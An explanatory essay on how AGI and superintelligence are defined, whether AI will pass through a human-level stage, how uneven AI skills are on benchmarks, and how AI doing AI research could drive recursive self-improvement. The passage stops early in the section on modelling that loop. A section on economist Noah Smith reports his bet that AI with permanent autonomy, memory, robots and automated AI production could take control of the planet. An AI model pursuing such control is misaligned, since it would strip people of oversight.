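# Artificial superintelligence in charge of everyday life, and whether it comes by way of human-level AI

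## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and the two questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work a person can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that does nearly all of that work far better than people do. Researchers disagree about where each begins, so one group can call a system AGI while another denies that it is. Both terms concern breadth as well as strength, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is neither AGI nor ASI.

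The first question about such systems is whether AI will spend some time at roughly human ability before it becomes superintelligent, or pass that level with little or no pause. The second is what happens if superintelligent systems come to run power grids and public offices and make many of people's daily choices. The first question matters to the second because a period of human-level AI would let people hand over work in stages, see what goes wrong and take some of it back. Without that period, they would have to get more of it right beforehand.

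### The definitions

The most detailed recent definitions come from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, since revised), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as one person, meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than "human-level" suggests to many readers, because the median person cannot practise law or read Korean, and the system may still fail at some tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start.

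Their bar for ASI is much higher, because they compare the system with organisations. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less, on virtually any task people care about. A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If the group had 20,000 experts, they would put in 200,000 years of skilled labour, which the ASI would outdo within a year.

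The definition limits the imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without a fixed date, the standard for ASI would keep rising. A group with unlimited tools could also always match an ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They rejected it because people with AI assistance might still contribute something far into the superhuman range, which would raise the threshold a lot. They also thought the test could mislead, because even if nobody could add to the system's thinking, people would still be needed to get results from it that people find worthwhile. This second objection matters a lot for a system that schedules trains or assesses benefit claims, since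 much of the job is knowing what people want.

Behind these informal bars is a formal measure that two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance across every task that a computer program could pose:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all tasks μ. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn in a task, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and the 2026 paper does not apply it literally. Genewein and colleagues take from it the idea of a continuum with no special point at human level. Its theoretical maximum, an idealised agent called AIXI that no computer can run, lies well above their ASI. They add that a smooth overall score is compatible with very uneven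 abilities, far above people in some skills and below them in others.

A narrow superhuman system is better than any person in one field and weak or useless outside it. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They don't count either as ASI.

Older definitions set different thresholds. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He allowed no exceptions because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better ones, an early version of what people now call recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher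 Nick Bostrom required only that an intellect greatly exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all" domains of interest, which allows for a few gaps. His wording also leaves open whether the humans in question are typical people, the best ones or whole institutions.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels in *Levels of AGI* (2024). An Emerging system is about equal to an unskilled person. A Competent system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. They grade narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be a Superhuman narrow system, but they reserve "ASI" for Superhuman general systems. Genewein and colleagues equate their own AGI with Competent AGI. The match is not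 quite exact, because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, and the median translator translates much better than the median person.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives shorter definitions that add learning and goal-setting. It defines an AGI as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and an ASI as one that surpasses people in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals. Ability and initiative are separate, though, because a system could outdo every living expert and still do nothing until someone gave it an instruction.

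### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that is far better than the best living person at every kind of mental work, from mathematics to tax law. On the hardest open problems, though, a well-run group of 30,000 specialists with ten years to work still gets further than the system does. Now suppose there is a second version, identical except that it is worse than a child at telling when someone in a negotiation is bluffing.

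| Definition | Whom the system has to beat | The system as described | The version that cannot spot a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest person, in every activity | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans, in virtually all domains | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Morris and colleagues' top level | Every individual, across a wide range of tasks | ASI | Probably still ASI |
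| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Large groups of experts, in virtually all domains | Above AGI, below ASI | Above AGI, below ASI |

Most people would call the system in the last row superintelligent, but it does not meet the most recent definition. Genewein and colleagues write that even a system that only matches human experts, but does so across a broad range of fields, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no one person is an expert in everything. They place such a system between their two terms and do not name it.

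### Three forms of the route question

A human-level stage is a period in which the best AI is generally about as able as a person and not yet far beyond. The route question has three possible answers:

- There is a long stage. AI reaches general human ability and stays in that region for many years, so that institutions can adjust to it as they adjusted to earlier technologies.
- There is a brief stage. AI reaches the same region and leaves it within months, or a year or two.
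- There is no stage. When AI finally becomes competent at the last important skills it lacked, its other skills are already far above anyone's, and at no point does it resemble a person in overall ability.

People often call the third possibility "skipping AGI", and much of the argument about it is over what "AGI" means. Under Genewein and colleagues' definitions, any ASI also meets the minimum for AGI, so AI can't skip AGI on the way to ASI. Skipping is possible if AGI instead means a range around human ability, with an upper limit as well as a lower one. Two forecasters who both expect AI to become passable at its last weak skill in 2030, with all its other skills superhuman by then, could describe that same forecast differently, one as AGI arriving in 2030 and the other as AI skipping the human level.

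Where the stage ends matters just as much. Suppose AI overtakes the median person, then the best individuals two years later, and then organisations of tens of thousands of experts seven years after that. The stage lasts two years by Good's standard for its end and nine by Genewein and colleagues' standard. For the last seven of those nine years, AI would already outperform every individual, so the longer figure would not be evidence that AI will stay near human ability for long.

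With the terms defined, the remaining questions are how quickly AGI would lead to ASI and whether the various skills would arrive together. Genewein and colleagues make a rough calculation of the speed using "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. If getting from AGI to ASI took a thousandfold increase in effective compute, that trend would cover it in three years. A millionfold increase would take six. Nobody knows the true multiple, and they stress that each of the three factors is uncertain. They also do not know how ability responds to compute. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute again, exponential growth in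 compute produces only linear progress. AI that speeds up AI research could push the rate well above the trend.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collections of AI systems working together. Computers can run faster, hold more in memory and copy themselves exactly, and these advantages grow with computing power. I find this a fairly convincing argument against a permanent halt at the human level.

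The argument is much weaker on how long the climb through the human range would take, since it is also consistent with a slow climb. The authors allow that progress under present methods may run into its limits by the end of the decade. They also allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects no larger than those of the internet and a pace that societies can adapt to.

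### What macro scale means

A decision is macro-scale when it affects a whole population at once. In infrastructure, for example, when electricity demand exceeds supply on a cold evening, a grid operator must choose which districts lose power so that the rest of the network stays up, and a single instruction determines the outcome for millions of households.

Public services reach the same scale through rules. A clerk who misreads the rule for a disability benefit wrongs the people who come to her desk, but software that misapplies it repeats the error for every claimant in the country. Governments are already bringing AI into public services, though in modest roles. ABC Color's *Trump ordena que su Gobierno use el término "superinteligencia"* (2026) describes an AI-supported renewal of US federal online services to make it easier to apply for passports and obtain public benefits.

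Daily life is different because nobody issues an order. Millions of people ask an assistant where to buy groceries, and each is free to ignore the answer. If most of them follow it, the company that runs the assistant can change the whole grocery market through these private choices, because an update that slightly favours one chain can put its competitors out of business.

None of this requires superintelligence. How capable a system is and how much people have handed over to it are separate matters, and the second can grow faster than the first. People can give a mediocre program a role in which it affects everybody, and an ASI used only in a laboratory could affect hardly anyone.

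### The word in official use

Since September 2026 the US government has used "superintelligence" for something much broader than any of the definitions above. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and proposed "superintelligence" instead, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term.

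The proposal became policy a week later, when the White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Its full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as far as the law permits. Section 3 gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The U.S. Code (2024) defines that as a machine-based system that, for objectives people define, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition includes spam filters and chess programs. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, the order changes the vocabulary without changing which technologies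 federal law covers. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, so the official meaning may still change.

On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with provisions on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to ABC Color, the risks that the controls address include cyberattacks, a danger that existing models already pose. The accord's title is therefore not evidence that the signatories believe they have built an ASI in DeepMind's sense.

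The usage may spread to business. After the November midterm elections, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, and that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

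One official body with the new name has a remit that does include macro-scale decisions. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply.

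## Why AI may pass human level in most skills before it reaches it in all

Chess programs overtook the best human players in 2006 and kept improving at about the same rate. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) tracks them by Elo rating, a scale on which a beginner has about 800 points and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. A program played at about 800 in 1957. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, and by July 2020 the best program stood at 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year after that. The 1957 figure is rough, and ratings from games between programs are not strictly comparable with ratings from games between people, but there is no sign of a pause at human level.

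The rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is the difference in points. The 2020 program was rated 676 points above the human record, so its expected score against the best player in history would be 98%.

Nothing about a computer makes human ability a natural place to stop, because engineers can keep adding speed and memory.

### Copying people and going beyond them

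Much of today's AI learned from people, though, and this may slow its progress near human level. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. At this stage it does best by writing what a person would have written, mistakes included. It improves quickly while there is plenty of human knowledge to absorb, then more slowly as less remains.

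A model limited to imitating people can still know more than any one of them, because it learns from chemists, tax lawyers and translators at once. It can do so and still be no better at chemistry than a good chemist. If imitation were the only method, AI might go a long time without surpassing good specialists in their own fields, even though its knowledge covered more fields than any person's.

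Reinforcement learning offers a way past the limits of imitating people. The system tries something, gets a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score does not depend on how closely the system imitates anyone, so the system can find methods that no person has used.

In games, the system can get its practice by self-play, with a copy of itself as the opponent. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting with only the rules:

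1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program searches ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search preferred and predicts the result that actually occurred.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves again.

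A program that learns by playing itself never runs out of games worth learning from, because its opponent improves at the same pace. AlphaZero's chess rating was just below 3500 in 2017, according to its creators. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that learned only from self-play won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, five months earlier.

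Genewein and colleagues think language models may get past a shortage of human data in a similar way, by acting in simulations and in the real world and learning from what happens. This works best when a computer can score the results, for example by checking a mathematical proof line by line or running software to see whether it works. No program can reliably score a letter of condolence for tact, so developers have to rely on human raters, who can't reward an improvement they don't recognise. Reinforcement learning should therefore push some skills far beyond human level and leave others close to it.

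### How long machines took to cross the human range

Even if AI does not stop at human level, it could take a long time to progress from matching weak human performers to matching the best. Some people expect AI to cross this range very quickly. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out their argument before rejecting it: all human brains have nearly the same design, so the least and most intelligent people must be close together on any scale that also includes mice and superintelligences, and AI will cross the gap "in a blink". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a diagram that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side.

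In most tasks with good records, progress was far slower than that. The table combines the chess and Go figures with figures from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020). ImageNet is a test of labelling photographs.

| Task | Machines reach beginner level | Machines pass the best human level | Years between |
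|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts also found that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game.

Photographs are the exception, perhaps partly because people rarely practise labelling them. The "beginners" were five people the researchers asked to try the test, and their median accuracy was 81%. The "best human" was one of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images, and scored 94.9%. A program beat that score in 2015, with 95.5%. If thousands of people had trained for the test from childhood, as they do for chess, the best of them might have stayed ahead for longer. Programs also took more than 14 years to match the untrained volunteers,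 whereas the first complete chess program could already play like a human beginner.

In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander found the historical data convincing and asked how to square them with the common-sense case for a narrow human range. One answer, from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, is that similar brains can perform very differently because each of us carries slightly harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but that doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or improve. The similarity of human brains is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to get from an average person's ability to a genius's.

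The same work has some evidence that the human range is wide. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while somebody scored 100. However, such comparisons mix talent with training. A chess champion has had thousands of hours of practice that a beginner hasn't, so the 49 years may reflect the distance between novices and experts more than the distance between an average mind and a brilliant one.

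Games may also be a poor guide because doubling a chess program's hardware seems to improve its play much less than doubling brain size would improve a person's. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, notes that a chess program gains only 30 to 60 Elo points when its hardware doubles, and roughly estimates that a person would gain 300 if their brain doubled in size. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so the gain in intelligence would be roughly two standard deviations. She converts this into Elo points using a chess author's unsupported guess.

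The 2,000 points between a beginner and a world champion would take about 7 doublings at that rate and between 33 and 67 at the programs' rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' trend, 7 doublings take two years and 33 to 67 take ten to twenty. Grace calls each of her correlations problematic, and nobody knows which rate is closer for general AI. But the calculation explains how one person can look at the chess record and expect AI to spend decades at human level, while another expects a couple of years.

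### Recent benchmarks

On some recent tests, AI systems have gone from near-total failure to high scores within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as the fair comparison with other models.

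FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), although on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50.

These months can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess, because each test covers only part of the human range. People solve everything on ARC-AGI-3, so the whole rise there took place at or below ordinary human ability. Most people couldn't solve a single Tier 4 problem, so that rise took place within the range of specialists. Test designers also aim for problems just beyond current systems, so AI is likely to master a test soon after it starts making progress on it. Still, a rise from 5% to nearly 100% on research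 mathematics in 14 months is hard to reconcile with a forecast that AI will cross the human range in every skill as slowly as it did in chess.

### Six skills together

So far each skill has had its own history, but a general system needs all of them. An invented example shows how they combine. On a scale where the median person is 0, a top expert is 2 and a large group of experts is 4, suppose an AI has six skills and each gains 2 points a year:

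| Skill | Start | After 1.5 years | After 2.5 years | After 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | −3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Judging a scene by eye | −1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Planning | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Writing | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Factual knowledge | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

After a year and a half, the AI can learn on the job as well as the median person, so it meets the minimum for AGI in every skill. By then it is at least as good as a top expert in the other five skills, and in three of those it matches or beats a large group. It becomes an ASI after three and a half years, when its weakest skill reaches 4.

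The system does not resemble a person at any point in the table. All six skills could fall between the median person and a top expert at the same time only if the strongest were no more than 2 points ahead of the weakest, and here it is 6 points ahead. At most three skills are in that range at once.

Unevenness does not shorten the time between AGI and ASI, however. If the weakest skill starts at m and every skill gains r points a year, AGI arrives after (0 − m)/r years and ASI after (4 − m)/r, so the gap is 4/r years. At two points a year, the gap is two years whether the weakest skill starts at −3 or at −30. At half a point a year, it is eight years. Grace similarly concluded that combining many skills that each cross the human range gradually, at different times, probably doesn't produce a sudden change in general performance.

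A discovery could remove the interval altogether. Suppose the AI makes no progress at learning on the job for three years, and then researchers find a new method that raises that skill from −3 to 4 at once. The other five skills are at 5 or above by then, so the system goes from failing the minimum for AGI to being an ASI without passing through a human-level stage.

If the same discovery produced a smaller jump, lifting the skill only to 0, the system would meet the minimum for AGI in year 3 and become an ASI in year 5. Even with the full jump, people would have had some warning, because the AI would have matched or outperformed large groups of experts in five of the six skills for the six months before the discovery. But they might not have recognised the warning if they were waiting for a machine that could hold down a job like a person.

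### How uneven AI was in 2025 and 2026

Real systems have profiles like this. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a higher bar than the median person. The paper tests models on the kinds of tasks psychologists use to test people, in ten areas worth 10 points each, so a score of 100 means AGI. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), a critique of the method, lists the areas.

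| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had full marks in two areas and none in another. The true spread is probably wider, since the maximum score in each area is 10 and a model that has read more than any person could in a thousand lifetimes gets no extra credit for it. The zero also doesn't show in the totals. Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next can count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. He adds that many models compensate by working with very large amounts of text at once or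 by looking things up in an external store.

The scores give some support to both versions of the six-skill example. GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. Three of them had improved by GPT-5, though none to full marks, which looks like a gradual climb. The fourth, storing long-term memories, was still at zero more than two years later and seems more likely to need a discovery. Two models are too few to tell a slow climb from a series of jumps. Laboratories have also released much stronger systems since October 2025, so the table is better evidence of how uneven AI can be than of its current weaknesses.

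A system can also be uneven within one skill. The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes with 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the length dropped to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

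Whether such a system is at human level depends on its use. A programmer who can check the result and try again may be happy with a model that completes half of its five-hour tasks. Setting railway signals without supervision requires a success rate far above 80%, and by that standard the same model would be well below human level. METR has little data on the longest tasks, and it attributed an upper estimate of more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5 to noise. The task length at which models succeed half the time has also risen a lot since then. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most its tasks can measure.

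### Whether the last skill would arrive in a jump

Skipping the human-level stage requires the weakest skill to improve by seven points at once. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts had confirmed only about five technological jumps equivalent to more than ten years. At the pace of the other skills, the jump in the example equals three and a half years of progress, which would not be extraordinary. But the weakest skill had not been improving at all, so at its own pace the jump would never have happened. AI Impacts deals separately with cases where a measure first rises from zero. It doubts that any important measure starts high, because there is nearly always a broader one on which people had already made progress.

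A common argument for expecting a large jump anyway comes from human evolution. Humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees in some respects, such as building cities and discovering physics, yet only a short period of evolution separates the two. If a small change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a small change to an AI might too. One version of the argument attributes the difference mainly to brain size, which would mean that adding hardware to an AI of roughly animal-level ability could suddenly make it far more capable.

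AI Impacts has two replies to the general argument. The first is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at physics. It is unclear that early humans were so much better at surviving and reproducing than their relatives, so the apparent leap may only reflect a change in what we are measuring. If a breeder had selected apes for scientific ability, there might have been many intermediate steps, including chimpanzee-sized brains that were rather poor at science. AI developers are like that breeder, because they train systems directly for the abilities they want. The second reply is that humans' success may come less from each person's intelligence than from language, which lets people build on one another's discoveries.

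On brain size, the project points out that if extra hardware gave outsized gains, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time AI reached any given level, rather than adding it at the end. This describes the industry well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Developers therefore have no large reserve of unused hardware to add suddenly, although a new method could still use the existing hardware far better.

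AI Impacts considers the evolutionary argument weak but doesn't dismiss it. Its researchers would take it more seriously if individual people turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution had plausibly been selecting for, or if individual intelligence explained most of our success.

The project also considers a version of the six-skill example in which self-driving cars become common only once they are safe in every respect. By then they are far better than people at noticing cyclists, so bicycle safety improves suddenly. The researchers answer that a machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so cars had superhuman navigation long before they could steer themselves. Similarly, a person could handle the on-the-job learning while the AI did everything else, and most of the benefits would arrive gradually.

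Combining human and AI abilities works for some skills and not for others. A navigation system can give a driver directions, but it can't make the driver react as fast as it does. If a job requires thousands of decisions a second, a human partner slows the whole system to human speed, and the gain comes only when the AI can work alone. A breakthrough in the last skill the AI lacks could therefore change little in an office where people had been filling the gap, but a great deal on an electricity grid, where people are too slow to fill it.

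Money is another reason to expect gradual improvement. If AI lacks only one skill it needs to do a huge amount of paid work, companies will spend heavily on that skill and sell partial solutions as soon as they have any. Spending can't guarantee gradual progress, since researchers may need one idea that nobody has had, but it makes a valuable skill unlikely to stay at −3 for lack of effort.

### Whether there is a human level to pass

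Several critics reject the single scale of intelligence that terms like "human level" assume. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. He points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each superhuman at something but none better than us at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do none of it best.

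Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, objects to the word "general" in AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because we compare him with other people, and who is bad at it compared with a program that isn't particularly hard to write. The paper proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important, and judging them by how quickly they pick up new tasks.

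Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general in a deeper sense, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right about the brain and still disagree about AI. If generality is a single ability that people have and machines lack, discovering how to give it to machines might improve all their weak skills at once. If there are only many separate skills, AI developers will have to keep finding the weak ones and improving them.

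People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists a reason to assign them a single score. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate over AGI has made little reference to this research. The pattern may not hold for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests without the other abilities that go with a high score in people. GPT-5 shows a similar mismatch, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories.

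The objection defeats any claim that an uneven system is at human level overall, because the answer depends on how the skills are weighted and no set of weights is correct. At the start of the six-skill example, the unweighted average of the scores is 0.33, slightly better than the median person. If learning on the job gets half of the total weight, the average falls to −1.

This argument weakens the idea of superintelligence much less. After three and a half years, every skill in the example is at 4 or above, and so is every possible average. A system that is better than people at each task is better overall, however the tasks are weighted. Kelly's trade-offs don't rule this out, because a general system could be worse at chess than a specialised chess program and still beat every person who has ever played. Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a theorem that no learning method is best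 for every problem, but the theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. An ASI only has to do well on virtually all the tasks people care about.

If the critics are right about the scale, they have a good argument against a human-level stage and a weaker one against what might come after it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the first argument. They expect AI to gain a broad range of abilities without ever being humanlike overall, and they follow the philosopher Susan Schneider in warning that anyone who waits for a humanlike phase could be caught off guard. They also doubt that AI will end up superintelligent in the strict sense, because people will probably remain better at something as long as AI has a different architecture from ours.

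The economist Noah Smith draws the opposite conclusion from the same unevenness, arguing in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI is already superintelligent. He says computers have long had superhuman speed and memory, and lacked only language and the ability to handle concepts. Language models added those at a roughly human level, and the combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes or be an expert in every field at once. He says AI doesn't have to be better than people at everything, since people took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees.

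Smith's AI is not an ASI in DeepMind's sense, because he counts only its strongest skills. He suspects that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant or recommending a film, since people may already be close to the best possible. But an AI might not need to surpass people at such tasks to become more powerful than they are. Smith bets that AI could take control of the planet today if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and fully automated production of AI. He concedes that he may be wrong about the timing. Long-term memory is the ability for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

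## How AI that does AI research could lead to superintelligence

AI may become superhuman at AI research while it is still weak at other skills. AI research is unusual because progress in it can improve every other skill too. Better research produces better AI systems, which can then take over more of the research and do it faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and I. J. Good anticipated it in 1965. If it ran fast enough, AI could go from a useful research assistant to a superintelligence within a few years, or even months, and spend very little of that time near human ability.

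### One turn of the loop

Much of the progress in AI software comes from a routine that research teams repeat many times:

1. Someone proposes a change to how a model learns, such as a new way of scoring its answers.
2. The team writes the code and tries the change on a small model.
3. They look at the results, decide whether the gain is real and choose what to try next.
4. The changes that work go into the training of the next large model.
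5. The company gives that model to its own researchers, who use it to go through the first four steps faster.

AI already does a lot of the coding in AI research. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. People still make most of the decisions about which experiments are worth running, which takes a skill that researchers call "research taste".

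Faster coding speeds up research only a limited amount if the other steps take as long as before. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of coding, two of deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and three of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks, so the team is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI did all the coding and thinking instantly, the three weeks of waiting would remain, and the team would be 3.3 times as fast. To go faster still, the team would need more computing power or better taste in choosing experiments. An AI that could get the same result from half as many experiments would cut those three weeks to a week and a half.

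The example understates the gain somewhat, since a team that can produce code with almost no effort will choose projects that need more of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would raise productivity once people adjust in this way. In every economic model he tried, Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily write long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

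### Why the loop does not need AGI

To run this loop without people, an AI has to be superhuman at AI research, but it doesn't have to be good at anything else. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, calls such a system a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines an SAR roughly as an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

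A system could meet that description and still be worse than the median person at reading social cues or learning a new job, which would make it a SAR but not an AGI. This gives AI a plausible way to skip the human level. In the six-skill example, AI can't get better at learning on the job until researchers discover a new method, and a SAR could make that discovery much sooner than people would. The SAR could also work on all the weak skills at once.

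AI research may need more general ability than this suggests. A researcher has to plan work over months, notice when a result is suspiciously good, and learn from failed projects. An AI that can do all of that may already be close to AGI. Some skills also depend on information from outside the laboratory. To learn how patients respond to a treatment, an AI has to wait for them to respond, however quickly it can rewrite its own training code. So a SAR should be able to speed up progress in mathematics and programming much more than in nursing or diplomacy, at least at first.

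### How fast the loop could run

Economists model the loop with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company can get from a given amount of hardware. Cumulative research input is all the research ever done on the problem.

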